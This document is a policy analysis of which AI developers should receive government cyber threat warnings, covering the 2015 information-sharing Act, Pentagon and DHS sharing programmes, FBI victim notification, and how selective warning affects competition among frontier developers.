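# Which AI developers should receive government threat warnings, and what selective warning does to competition

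## What a government threat warning is and how its recipients are chosen

A government threat warning is information that a government gives a company about a hostile actor's intentions or methods, or about whether the actor may already have broken into that company or a similar one. American agencies have long given such warnings to banks, utilities and defence contractors. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level, are newer recipients. They are unusual targets for theft because anyone who copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, can run the model on other computers without the developer's monitoring or usage restrictions.

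A government sometimes learns of a theft before the victim does, mostly because it looks at different computers. A developer's security staff watch the developer's own network, where a theft can be hard to notice because copying a file leaves the original in place and an intruder who logs in with a real employee's password may leave little trace. An intelligence agency may have access to the server where a hacking group stores what it steals, or may intercept a message in which a member of the group reports success. Police who seize a criminal's computers can find files from companies that never knew of a break-in.

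Industry sometimes learns of a threat before the government does. CNAS's *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), a commentary from a Washington think tank, gives two examples. In May 2000 a financial-industry body knew of the ILOVEYOU virus hours before the government did, and did not alert the relevant agencies directly. In November 2025 the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model to carry out most of an espionage campaign, which Anthropic had detected through its own monitoring. Anthropic could detect that misuse because the model was running on its service, but a developer has no logs to check once a thief runs copied weights elsewhere.

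With most stolen data, a prompt warning lets the victim undo some of the harm. A bank can cancel card numbers, and an employer can reset passwords. A developer that learns its model weights have been copied can still close the route the thief used and protect its next model, but it cannot disable the copy or get it back. The firms with the most to gain from a warning may therefore be those the thief has not yet reached. State-backed groups do attack one firm after another in an industry. In Operation Aurora, in 2009, Chinese state-sponsored attackers took intellectual property from Google and dozens of other technology companies, according to CNAS. But every extra recipient is a competitor who may learn of the victim's trouble. Each one also adds to the risk that the thief finds out the theft has been noticed.

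### Four kinds of warning

Warnings differ in what they contain, and the contents go a long way towards settling who can receive them.

A victim notification is a message to a single organisation that somebody appears to have attacked it or to be about to. It may be just a phone call from an FBI agent with a date, an account name and an internet address to look for. The recipient doesn't need a security clearance or membership of any group.

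A feed of indicators is a stream of technical signs of attack, such as internet addresses, domain names and file fingerprints, that a defender can search for or block. The US government's feed is called Automated Indicator Sharing. According to *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), a briefing by Congress's research service, CRS, an organisation joins by agreeing in writing and setting up a server that connects to its security equipment. The server then receives indicators automatically, most of them from government agencies. Delivery is fast, but the indicators come with little context, so a firm can block a hostile address without learning who was using it or what they were after.

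A classified briefing can give more detail, including who the group is, what it wants and how the agency knows. Only people with security clearances can receive the briefing, and a company that wants to keep the documents on its premises needs a facility clearance, a government finding that it may hold classified information. The government has shared classified material with defence contractors through the Pentagon's Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Program, and classified indicators with network providers through Enhanced Cybersecurity Services.

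Anyone can read a public advisory, such as the September 2026 advisory on distillation (training one model on another's outputs, which copies abilities without taking the weights). Because attackers can read it too, the agency has to leave out anything it doesn't want them to know.

### Sanitised warnings and the Traffic Light Protocol

To warn a firm without clearances, an agency can write a sanitised version of a classified report, leaving out details that would reveal the source. Suppose the report describes an informant in a named hacking group who watched a colleague copy files through a contractor's account on 3 March. The sanitised warning might ask the developer to check contractor accounts for large outbound transfers in early March. That is enough to start a search, and it protects the informant. But the developer can't judge how good the evidence is, so a security chief with forty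 other alerts that morning may well check this one last. Automated feeds also rely on separating facts from their sources. CRS notes that an indicator can come out of a classified operation and still be unclassified.

An agency can also remove the victim's name from the warning. This hides the victim's identity well when it could be any of several thousand banks, but with only a handful of AI developers, a recipient can probably make a decent guess.

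Unclassified warnings usually carry limits on sharing too. Issuers commonly state these limits using the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams.

| Label | How far a recipient may pass the information |
|---|---|
| RED | No further than the individuals who received it |
| AMBER+STRICT | Within the recipient's own organisation, to people who need it |
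| AMBER | Within the organisation and to its clients, where they need it |
| GREEN | Around the recipient's wider community, but not in public |
| CLEAR | To anyone |

A warning's sharing label can matter as much as the choice of first recipient. If an agency marks a warning to one developer AMBER, the developer may tell its staff and clients but not its rivals, whereas a warning marked GREEN could reach every competitor the same day. A RED label can cause a different problem, because the executive who receives the warning cannot brief the engineers who would search the logs until the agency agrees.

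### Three rules for choosing recipients

For concreteness, suppose eight American companies count as frontier developers. An agency intercepts a message in which a foreign hacking group boasts of having copied the weights of a new model. Details in the message fit one company, call it Firm C, better than the other seven, and the agency is fairly confident but not certain. Three of the eight firms hold facility clearances. Firm C does not. The agency could follow any of these rules:

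- Under the victim-only rule, a government warns only the firm that appears to have been attacked, so the agency calls Firm C.
- Under the trusted-firm rule, it warns only firms that have passed a test such as a contract, a clearance or a partnership agreement, so here the agency briefs the three cleared firms.
- Under the all-developer rule, it warns every firm that meets a published definition of frontier developer, and all eight hear.

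The victim-only rule would not have settled whom to call if the message had fitted two firms equally well. The trusted-firm rule, applied strictly, leaves out the company that has probably had its weights stolen, which an agency seems very unlikely to do. The all-developer rule depends on how "developer" is defined, and a ninth company just outside the definition would get no warning despite having a model well worth stealing. An agency could also combine the rules, giving Firm C the full account and everyone else a sanitised paragraph. Few authors defend one rule outright, so a reader mostly has to infer the positions from how a law or programme picks its recipients.

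### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The main American statute on sharing of this sort is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. (Its usual abbreviation, CISA 2015, invites confusion with CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is a federal agency and not a law.) Much of the Act concerns what companies give to the government and to each other. The government's own warnings come under section 1502 of govinfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, the official text of the relevant part of the US Code. That section requires the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the secretaries of Homeland Security and Defense to write procedures for five sorts of sharing:

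1. classified indicators and defensive measures, with organisations that have appropriate clearances;
2. indicators and other threat information that the government can declassify, with "relevant" organisations;
3. unclassified indicators and defensive measures, with relevant organisations or, if appropriate, the public;
4. information about threats to particular organisations, with those organisations, if appropriate, so that they can prevent or limit the harm;
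5. best practices, through publication and outreach, with attention to small businesses.

This list covers all four kinds of warning, and its second item covers sanitising. It does not say how to choose among recipients. Section 1502 has no test of which organisations are relevant, and "if appropriate" lets the agency decide whether to notify a victim at all. An official could follow any of the three rules and still comply with the section.

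The procedures must also allow for real-time sharing and use existing channels, including ISACs, the membership bodies through which firms in one industry exchange threat information. Agencies need a way to tell recipients when an indicator turns out to be wrong. In the invented case, that could matter a good deal to Firm C if the intercepted boast proved untrue.

Firms have little say in who receives a warning. Under section 1503(f) of the Act, as published on govinfo, sharing an indicator with one company gives neither that company nor any other a right to similar information. So the seven developers that the agency did not call could not use the Act to demand what Firm C received, nor could Firm C use it to demand the next warning. The closest check is a reporting duty in section 1506 of the same text, which requires inspectors general to review every two years, among other matters, whether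 agencies shared indicators "in a timely and adequate manner with appropriate entities". This review takes place after the fact and leaves open who counts as appropriate.

**Protections for firms that share.** The Act protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". Section 1501 defines indicators broadly to include methods of attack, vulnerabilities and descriptions of what an intruder took, so a report of stolen model weights clearly qualifies. Section 1503(c) allows a company to share indicators with other companies or the government, and to receive indicators from them, for a cybersecurity purpose, despite any other law. Section 1505 blocks lawsuits against private firms for sharing or receiving this information if they follow the Act's terms.

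One of those terms requires a recipient to obey any lawful restriction that the supplier placed on sharing the indicator. A Traffic Light label is only a convention by itself, but this clause arguably gives it some legal force. A firm that ignored the label would presumably lose its protection from lawsuits, because it would no longer be sharing as the Act requires.

The Act creates no duty to share an indicator, or to warn others or act after receiving one. Firm C could take the agency's call and do nothing without violating the Act, though it might still be liable under a contract or another law.

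Antitrust law restricts dealings between competitors, so a firm's lawyers may worry whenever rivals swap information. Section 1503(e) exempts private firms that exchange indicators, defensive measures or help with a threat, so long as the purpose is to prevent, investigate or mitigate it. Under Section 1507(e), the Act does not permit price-fixing, dividing up a market, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, customer lists or competitive plans. Firm C could safely send a rival a message about the account the intruders used, but if it added how long the breach will delay its next model, the message would start to look like competitive planning. The exemption covers only what private firms do among themselves, so it does not address whether a government that warns three firms out of eight has distorted competition.

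A warned firm will often want to send evidence back, and section 1504 makes that less risky. Indicators that a firm gives the government under the Act are exempt from freedom-of-information requests and keep their trade-secret protection. Regulators may not use them in enforcement actions against a firm's lawful activities, but may use them to write cybersecurity rules. Prosecutors may use them in espionage and trade-secret cases.

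Section 1507(h) is the provision that bears most directly on selective warning. Under it, nothing in the Act "shall be construed to permit" a federal agency to make its sharing of indicators with a company conditional on the company's supplying indicators in return. This restricts how the Act can be read but does not ban such bargains outright. An agency cannot cite the Act as its authority for one, but if another law gave it that authority, section 1507(h) would not obviously take it away.

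The provision is also narrow, since it concerns only exchanging indicators for other indicators. It does not restrict the use of clearances, contracts or partnership agreements, the tests a trusted-firm rule would normally use. Section 1502 itself requires a clearance for access to classified indicators.

**Whether the Act reaches AI.** The Act does not specifically address artificial intelligence, as CRS points out. CNAS adds that the Department of Homeland Security's guidance on the Act, updated in November 2025, does not mention AI either, and argues that the resulting uncertainty discourages companies from sharing. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a membership body for exchanging threat intelligence, takes a milder view in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He thinks one could make a good argument that the existing definitions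 cover much of what AI requires, but he would like Congress to add things like distillation attacks. (Daniel is also a co-author of the CNAS commentary, so these are not two independent opinions.)

Distillation is harder to fit under the definitions Congress wrote in 2015, because a distiller can query a service that the developer offers to customers and may violate only the terms of use. Breaking into a network to copy weights is much closer to what Congress had in mind, and the definitions clearly cover it.

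### Two lapses and a December deadline

The Act's ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. The funding bill that reopened the government revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026 (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*). The Act was lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to CISA guidance cited in *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026). The February renewal ran to 30 September 2026 and applied retroactively from the original expiry (Wiley Connect, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*), which should help firms that kept sharing information during the gaps. In September, a stopgap funding bill moved the end date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends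 key cyber info-sharing law*).

The funding deadline was still unresolved on 6 December, according to KFBK News Radio's *Congress Faces Gov't Shutdown Deadline On Dec 11th* (2026). A week earlier, Trapnell (2026) wrote in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that another stopgap was the most likely outcome, with proposed end dates in February or March. Recent extensions of the Act were included in funding bills, so the next funding bill may also extend it, but that is a guess from past practice.

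A longer renewal of the information sharing law is stalled in Congress. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reports that the House version of the annual defence bill includes a ten-year extension but the Senate version does not. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee in charge, will support a long extension only with new limits on federal pressure over online speech, an issue unrelated to who receives warnings.

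It is unclear how much damage a third lapse would do. CNAS quotes a legislative staffer's estimate that expiry would cut flows of threat information by 80 to 90 per cent. Daniel, who is better placed than most to notice, told Roll Call in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term extension, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from joining. Short renewals covered most of the period he was describing, so it is a poor test of a long lapse. Still, the Act had by then lapsed for six straight weeks, and he described nothing close to the drop the staffer estimated.

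A lapse probably matters less for warnings that start with the government than for sharing among companies. CRS thinks the automated feed's technical systems might survive, since the Department of Homeland Security was already building them under other authorities before the Act. An agency could still telephone Firm C on 12 December, but if Firm C then called the other seven, it would do so without the Act's liability and antitrust protections. Daniel has noticed fewer alerts from CISA over the past year, which he attributes to cuts in staff and funding.

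## Two American programmes and who may join them

Officials who share threat information under the 2015 Act can choose almost any recipient, but agencies have published eligibility criteria for two programmes. These are the Pentagon's Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Program (the DIB CS Program) and the Department of Homeland Security's Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS). Both began with defence contractors and later opened to far more firms. Neither was designed for AI developers, so it is not immediately clear which developers would qualify.

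### What DIB CS members give and receive

The DIB CS Program started as a pilot in 2008, and the Pentagon wrote it into regulation in 2012, according to the Department of Defense (2016). A contractor applies through the DIBNet website. If the Pentagon confirms that the contractor is eligible, they sign a standard contract called the Framework Agreement. The contractor also names the employees who will deal with the programme and gives their citizenship and any security clearances. The government checks these details before it lets the employees act for the company.

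Members pay no fee and mostly contribute information about attacks on their own networks. Under the current rules, which the Department of Defense issued in 2024, the Framework Agreement commits both sides to share "to the greatest extent possible", but the rules only encourage members to send reports and set no minimum. In its cost estimates, the department assumes that each member sends five reports a year and spends two hours on each. Whether or not they join, defence contractors must separately report, within 72 hours, any cyber incident involving covered defence information, which roughly means sensitive but unclassified information connected with a defence contract.

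Reports go to the Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center, known as DC3. Suppose a shipbuilder's security team finds a malicious attachment in an engineer's inbox and sends it in. DC3's analysts can take the attachment apart, work out which addresses it contacts, and write up the findings without naming the shipbuilder. Other members can download the write-up and search their own systems for signs of the same attack. Members can also talk to DC3's analysts, attend quarterly meetings and get advice on repairing damage. They don't have to act on what they receive.

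Some members also get classified reports. To receive these electronically, a company needs a facility clearance at Secret level or higher, approved storage, an account for handling government encryption material, and access to the Department of Defense's secure communications. In 2016 the department estimated that setting this up cost about $4,500, so the expense is unlikely to keep a frontier developer out.

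A member must keep what it receives inside the company and share it only with US citizens who need it. This is stricter than the AMBER+STRICT label, which has no citizenship requirement. The member may not pass a report to another company, even if everyone there holds a clearance. An outside security firm can see the material only with the government's approval, and the member cannot build the material into its products. If the member stops being a defence contractor, it must return or destroy the material as the government directs.

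### From 2,650 eligible firms to 80,000

Under the 2012 rule, a contractor needed a clearance, the ability to safeguard classified information, an encryption account and a secure communications link. The Pentagon dropped the equipment and storage requirements in 2015 and confirmed the change in a 2016 final rule, but it still required a facility clearance. The current rule removed that requirement when it took effect in April 2024. A contractor now has to sign the Framework Agreement and own or operate an unclassified computer system that processes, stores or transmits covered defence information. It needs a clearance only for the classified reports.

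| Rule | Who could join | Pentagon's estimate of eligible firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Cleared contractors able to safeguard classified information | 2,650 |
| 2015–16 | Contractors with a facility clearance | 8,500 in 2015, growing to 12,000 by 2022 |
| 2024 | Contractors running an unclassified system that holds covered defence information | 80,000 |

The last row adds 68,000 newly eligible firms to the 12,000 that already qualified. The total is best read as an upper limit, because the Pentagon took 80,000 as the largest number of contractors that could be subject to the reporting duty. It acknowledged that a reporting clause in a contract does not prove that the firm holds any covered information.

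Only about 1,000 firms, or roughly 8 per cent of those eligible, belonged to the programme when the Pentagon published the 2024 rule. The Pentagon forecast that membership would reach 8,000 over nine years, with around 800 firms joining in most years. That looks optimistic, since only 266 firms applied in 2022 and nearly half of them were ineligible. DC3's *Defense Industrial Base Collaborative Information Sharing Environment Overview*, an undated web page, counts more than 1,100 contractors and government agencies as partners. If the page is recent, the programme has grown very slowly.

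The Pentagon's first reason for widening eligibility was the growing number of firms it was turning away. Ineligible contractors submitted 10 per cent of the 80 applications it received in 2016, and 45 per cent of applications in 2022. Rejected applicants rose from 8 a year to about 120, which accounts for more than half of the growth in applications.

Up to 80,000 contractors had to report attacks to the Pentagon, but under the old rule, which favoured cleared firms, only about 12,000 could join the programme that sent warnings. The Pentagon pointed out that smaller contractors have less to spend on security and can give an attacker a way to reach sensitive information. The old rule therefore left out some of the companies that most needed help.

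Widening the programme was also cheap. The Department of Defense estimated that a programme with 8,000 members would cost the government a little over $9 million a year, including $5.1 million for upkeep of the computer system that receives the reports.

The Pentagon received only four submissions when it asked for public comment. One commenter wanted cleared companies to keep their existing access and suggested that reports to uncleared firms explain why the information mattered. Another asked whether access might eventually depend on a company's security certification or assessment score. The Pentagon replied that the programme does not have those scores. The entry test therefore establishes that a company holds information the Pentagon wants to protect, but reveals very little about how well the company would protect a warning.

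### Applying the test to an AI developer

The interim rule from the Department of Defense (2015) defines "contractor" broadly, as anyone outside the government who has accepted any type of agreement to provide research, supplies or services to the Pentagon. Subcontractors also count. The size of the agreement doesn't matter, so a developer with one small research agreement is a contractor.

Covered defence information is defined narrowly. It must be unclassified, and the contractor must have received it from the Pentagon for a contract or produced or handled it in support of one. It must also belong to a category that needs protection, such as technical information with a military use or information under export control. The 2016 rule tied these categories more closely to a government-wide registry of controlled information. The developer must also own or operate the system that holds the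 information.

Here is how the test would probably treat four invented contracts:

- A developer tunes a model on restricted maintenance manuals for a fighter aircraft, and keeps the manuals on its own servers. It qualifies.
- A missile manufacturer hires a developer as a subcontractor and sends it controlled design specifications. The developer qualifies here too, although it has no direct contract with the Pentagon.
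- A Pentagon office buys ordinary chatbot subscriptions and forbids its staff to type in anything controlled. The developer is a contractor, but it holds no covered information, so it does not qualify on this contract.
- A developer installs a model on the government's own computers and never sees what users enter. It does not qualify unless controlled documents about the project end up on its own systems, which may well happen.

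Covered defence information is unclassified by definition, so a developer that did all its defence work on classified systems would not meet the test through that work. In practice, such a contract would usually generate some controlled but unclassified documents, which would be enough to meet it.

Firm C, the company in the earlier example that had probably lost its weights, holds no facility clearance. Until 2024 that alone would have made it ineligible for the programme. A contract like the one for maintenance manuals would now qualify it, but only to receive unclassified reports.

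Firm C does no defence work, so it does not meet the definition of a contractor and cannot join, however capable its model or valuable its weights. Even if the weights came under export control, they would not be covered defence information, because Firm C did not produce them in support of a defence contract. A machine shop with just one folder of controlled drawings can join.

This outcome is less perverse than it sounds. The Pentagon set up the programme to protect its own information on other people's computers, and the laws it cites for the programme concern that purpose. The Pentagon says the programme will refer ineligible applicants to other agencies, and the White House promises AI firms similar support in NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum. An FBI agent can also still telephone Firm C. But the company misses out on the routine flow of reports and on analysts who already know whom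 to call.

A developer that did get in would be limited in where it could use the material. Members may use it only on American systems that hold covered defence information or provide operationally critical support, meaning supplies or services the Pentagon has designated as essential to operations. Suppose a developer keeps its fighter manuals on a small, separate network and its model weights on a large training cluster. Read literally, the rule lets the developer search the small network for a hostile address but not the cluster, where a thief would look for the weights. The government can lift the restriction in writing, and it would be odd if it refused, but someone has to ask first, and the delay matters when an intruder may still be inside.

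The citizenship limit could also slow a response. If the engineer who best understands the cluster's logs is not a US citizen, the developer needs government permission before it can show that engineer the report. Membership depends on the developer's work for the Pentagon, so a company whose last defence contract ends has to leave the programme even if foreign hackers are still just as interested in it.

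### How ECS filtered traffic

With ECS, a company could benefit from classified information without holding a clearance. Cleared staff at a network provider handled the secret, and the customer bought the protection. The audit by the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Status of the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Program* (2014) describes the path an indicator took:

1. An agency supplied an indicator, such as a domain name that hackers were using, to the Department of Homeland Security.
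2. Analysts at US-CERT, the department's computer emergency team, checked that the indicator was relevant and did not expose private data.
3. US-CERT sent it over a classified link to a provider whose buildings, staff and equipment had passed a security review.
4. The provider loaded the indicator into equipment that handled its customers' traffic, and blocked or quarantined whatever matched.

A fact sheet that CISA published in May 2021 listed three services. One was "sinkholing" of domain names. Before connecting to a website, a computer looks up the site's numerical address, and a provider can block access to a hostile site by withholding the real address. Another service filtered incoming email. The third, netflow analysis, monitored records of connections and alerted the customer to suspicious ones without blocking them. Such records typically show which computers communicated, when,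 and how much data they exchanged, but not the content.

The customer would get an alert, or notice that an email had not arrived or a connection had failed, but would not receive the government's list. CISA's *Detection and Prevention* describes ECS as "not a threat feed". A large company could ask to receive indicators itself, for use only on its own network, if it met the same security requirements as a provider.

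Eligibility widened in three stages. The 2011 pilot that led to ECS was for defence contractors. In February 2013 the president ordered the Department of Homeland Security to extend the scheme to all 16 sectors that the government counts as critical infrastructure, including energy, banking and information technology. Officials still had to validate each customer as critical infrastructure before it could enrol. An AI developer might have argued that it belonged to the information technology sector, but the department would have decided.

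By November 2016 the Department of Homeland Security's *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS)* page described the service as open to US-based companies in general. CISA's 2021 fact sheet extended this to all US-based organisations, public or private. Any American frontier developer could then have signed up without a clearance or defence contract by contacting one of three providers, AT&T, Lumen or Viasat. ECS had come close to an all-developer rule for customers, although providers still had to pass the strict test of trust.

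### The 2011 pilot and the 2014 audit

The pilot ran for 90 days in 2011. *FOIA Cases*, a page from the American privacy group EPIC, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied signatures, which are descriptions of malicious code and suspicious network behaviour. AT&T, Verizon and CenturyLink used them to filter traffic for fifteen contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. Other accounts put the number of companies at about 20.

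Early reports were very positive. About halfway through the pilot, the deputy defence secretary, William Lynn, told an industry audience that it had produced hundreds of signatures "we wouldn't previously have seen" and stopped hundreds of attempted intrusions, Miles reports in *Sharing intelligence helps contractors strengthen cyber defenses*.

Later findings were much less favourable. According to press reports relayed by the trade site ExecutiveGov, only two of the 52 detected cases of malicious activity, under 4 per cent, came from NSA data that the companies did not already have, so the secret intelligence added little. These figures do not necessarily conflict with Lynn's, because he may have been counting individual emails or connections, and a single attack can produce many of them.

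The Pentagon commissioned Carnegie Mellon University to review the pilot, and SANS's *NewsBites* (2012), a newsletter from a security training organisation, summarised the findings. The review found that some of the NSA's signatures were already out of date when the pilot began, and that the information often did not help companies stop attacks they could not already handle themselves. But it also found that the carriers could be trusted with NSA data, that the government did not need to monitor private networks itself, and that companies with weaker defences gained the most. Defense Daily's *Cyber Command Chief Says DIB Pilot Has Taught DoD How To Better* reported that the head of US Cyber Command later acknowledged initial shortcomings in how the pilot shared data, but maintained that the industry had benefited.

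Two of the newsletter's editors disagreed about what this meant. John Pescatore, then an analyst at the research firm Gartner, thought it confirmed that intelligence agencies are generally no better than private industry at blocking attacks, though they are better at following attackers and gathering intelligence. Alan Paller, research director at SANS, thought the pilot had been a success for contractors outside the security business. He thought the big security vendors already knew some of the signatures but were not using them effectively to protect anyone else.

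Paller's point is a good reason not to treat 2 out of 52 as the value of government data to every company. The pilot's known participants included some of the largest defence contractors, which presumably had more threat data of their own than most firms. It is unclear whether a frontier developer resembles Lockheed Martin in this respect, since it can afford a strong security team but may not have decades of practice against foreign intelligence services. The figure also gives equal weight to all detections, whereas a developer might think it worth paying for a service that stopped one theft of weights after five years of catching nothing new.

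Pescatore's point matters more for choosing whom to warn. If agencies are mainly good at following attackers, their most useful knowledge may be that a particular group has got into a particular company. A network provider cannot load that into a filter, so somebody has to tell the company.

The DHS Office of Inspector General found other problems in 2014, more than a year after the Department of Homeland Security took charge. ECS protected 40 organisations, which came from only 3 of the 16 eligible sectors (defence, energy and communications). It had two working providers and had added none since the handover. Another 22 companies had signed agreements to become providers or to receive indicators themselves, but most did not yet have the necessary security. Vetting a company could take eight months. The department relied largely on the providers to find customers, and both told the auditors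 that it could do more to promote the scheme.

The indicators were also a weak point. US-CERT was sending out 50 to 60 indicators three times a week. One of the only two providers complained that some were redundant, that the formatting was inconsistent, and that most were unclassified and available from other sources. The auditors found that US-CERT could neither validate the accuracy of its indicators nor tell whether they were unique to ECS. Analysts were reviewing everything by hand. In May 2014 the department installed a system to manage and analyse the indicators, and the auditors closed that recommendation.

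In both programmes, widening eligibility did not by itself bring in many companies. That probably matters less for AI, because officials need a marketing campaign to enrol 80,000 contractors but could phone eight frontier developers individually. The quality of the data is the more worrying precedent, because a security team that keeps receiving indicators it already has may stop paying attention to them.

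### What became of ECS

ECS has probably ended, most likely after May 2021, but CISA does not appear to have announced when or why. HSToday reported that Viasat would join AT&T and Lumen as a provider, and the May 2021 fact sheet lists all three as taking customers.

The main sign that the programme may have ended is that CISA's *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS)* page is now marked as archived and possibly out of date. But the page introduces an old privacy assessment of the programme, so CISA could have archived it while the service continued.

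Other services now do some of the same work. In the 2023 fiscal year, Congress directed CISA to provide shared commercial cybersecurity services for critical infrastructure organisations, according to CISA (2025). CISA also runs a service that blocks lookups of hostile domain names. GovCIO Media's *This CISA Program Blocked Over 1B Threats to Critical Networks* reports that federal agencies, hospitals, schools and local utilities use it. The NSA offers defence contractors a similar filter that combines commercial threat data with its own, according to DC3's *DIB Support and Resources*.

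None of these services is an official successor to ECS. CISA may have decided that commercial data was good enough that the classified channel no longer justified eight-month security reviews. The 2011 and 2014 findings point that way, but this is a guess. ECS in 2021 was open to any American organisation, including AI developers, whereas the newer services mostly serve particular groups, such as government bodies, critical infrastructure and defence contractors.

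### What a filter could catch in a theft of weights

Suppose a foreign group sets out to steal the weights of Firm C, an ECS customer. The group emails an engineer a document containing malicious code. The code contacts a domain that the group controls and waits for instructions. The group then reaches the cluster, copies the weights and sends them to a server abroad.

A filter could quarantine the email, block the lookup of the group's domain, or flag the connection to the foreign server. Each step works only if the government already knows a specific indicator, such as the document's fingerprint or the server's address. Groups sometimes reuse their tools against several companies, in which case an indicator from the first victim can protect the second. But a careful group would register a new domain and rent a new server for each target, so the filter would have nothing to match.

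The size of the weights is only a limited help in detecting theft. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours, and netflow records would show a very large transfer. But developers routinely move large files, and a thief can slow down. At ten megabits per second, the copy takes about nine days and looks much more like ordinary traffic. Firm C's own staff, who know which machines should be sending data where, are better placed to notice this than a provider with a list of hostile addresses.

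Some thefts would bypass the filter. An employee could carry the weights out on a drive. An intruder with a stolen password could log in from an address nobody has flagged and copy the files to a popular cloud storage service, which no provider would block. If Firm C rents its computers from a cloud company, the weights may leave through the cloud company's network and never cross the provider's equipment. Distillation would also bypass it, because a distiller's queries look like any other customer's.

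The more basic limitation is that a filter acts only on traffic that passes after the provider has loaded the indicator. In the original example, the agency intercepted a boast that the group already had the weights. Adding the group's server to the ECS list that afternoon might have blocked a second theft, but Firm C would not have learned of the first. Nor could Firm C have searched its old logs for the server's address, because it never saw the list. It would have needed a direct warning to find out what it had lost and to close the route the thief used.

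## The case for warning only the apparent victim

An agency could give that direct warning by phoning only Firm C. American and British agencies follow this victim-only rule often enough that their reasons are fairly easy to infer.

The main argument for warning only the apparent victim is speed. Firm C can disable the account the thief used, save its logs before the system overwrites them, and check how much data left the network. The other seven developers can't do any of this for it. A 2023 break-in at Microsoft illustrates this, although there the tip came from a customer. Hackers linked to China were reading email on Microsoft's cloud service, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that examined major cyber incidents. The State Department noticed strange access to its mailboxes on 15 June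 and told Microsoft the next day. Within two weeks Microsoft had worked out that the hackers were forging login tokens with a stolen signing key, and had disabled the key. It eventually identified victims in 22 organisations, plus 503 personal accounts. Microsoft could do this because it had the records and controlled the key.

Warning one firm also keeps the secret among the fewest people, which matters most while the intruder is still inside. The FBI often asks a victim for permission to monitor its network and watch the intruder, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's 2019 *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Cyber Victim Notification Process*. Monitoring is useful only if the intruder suspects nothing. Agents told the auditors that even a duplicate call from another agency could scare a victim that had agreed to monitoring, or compromise secret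 surveillance already under way. Calling seven more companies would presumably increase the risk of exposure.

Finally, warning only the victim keeps its rivals from learning about the breach. This also helps the government, because a company doesn't have to help the FBI without a subpoena or other legal process. Some agents avoided registering companies as victims in the FBI's case system because doing so could trigger an official letter about crime victims' rights, and one said he feared the letter would upset fragile agreements on monitoring. Learning that seven competitors had heard about the breach would probably make a company less cooperative than such a letter would.

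### Where agencies already do this

At the time of the audit by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, an FBI unit called CyWatch collected reports of possible victims and rated their severity. A supervisor at headquarters decided whether to notify each victim, and the local field office made contact. Agents could phone or email, but they preferred to visit unless they already knew the company. The FBI's tracking system held 20,803 notifications by December 2017, according to the audit.

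The test for deciding whether to notify is secret. The privacy group EPIC sued for the procedures and received them with the test, timing and method blacked out (EPIC, 2017). An older version of the FBI's *Cyber Division Policy Implementation Guide* has similar gaps, but describes a policy meant to "strongly favor victim notification". Under the guide, agents should consider notifying even when it may interfere with another investigation, if it would protect Americans or national infrastructure from significant harm. The guide also commits the division to sharing information with the wider network-defence community, so victims were not the only possible audience.

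Individual notices can reach many organisations. By August 2025 the FBI had told at least 600 that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage group best known for breaking into telephone companies, was interested in their systems, according to Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says* (2025). American and allied agencies published an advisory about the group at the same time.

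Section 4 of Executive Order 13636, the 2013 order that also extended ECS to critical infrastructure, requires agencies across the government to produce timely unclassified reports of threats to "a specific targeted entity" (Federal Register, 2013). The Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security must have a process for getting each report to that entity quickly. Classified reports can go to critical infrastructure companies authorized to receive them. In the running example, the intercepted boast should lead to an unclassified report for Firm C, though perhaps with little detail, because the order also requires agencies to protect their sources.

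The order required a system to track these reports, but the system worked badly. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General interviewed 31 field agents, and 29 of them did not use the category that flagged a notification for the system. The Department of Homeland Security apparently left out most of its own notifications. In one national security case, the auditors could find only about a third of the notifications they looked for. The FBI therefore could not tell whether it had notified every victim it knew of.

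CISA's pre-ransomware notifications follow the victim-only rule more closely. Ransomware gangs encrypt an organisation's files and demand payment, but they usually need some time inside the network first. According to CISA's *JCDC Cultivates Pre-Ransomware Notification Capability* (2023), researchers, infrastructure providers and threat intelligence companies tell CISA about signs of an early break-in, and CISA contacts the organisation. CISA's Clayton Romans explains in *Getting Ahead of the Ransomware Epidemic* that the aim is to stop the attack before it does damage.

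CISA sent more than 1,200 of these notifications in 2023 and shared 294 of them with 27 partner countries, Cybersecurity Dive reported. DeGrazia's *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You* puts the latest total at more than 4,300 since late 2022, with an estimated $9 billion in damage potentially prevented. That estimate, about $2 million per notification, depends on guesses about attacks that never happened, so it is best treated as rough.

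The programme also depended heavily on David Stern, reportedly the only CISA employee managing the notifications. He resigned in December 2025 after refusing a forced transfer, according to Rankiteo's *CISA’s Pre-Ransomware Notification Initiative Faces Disruption After Key Staffer’s Departure* (2025), which cites four unnamed sources. It is unclear how many notifications CISA has sent since.

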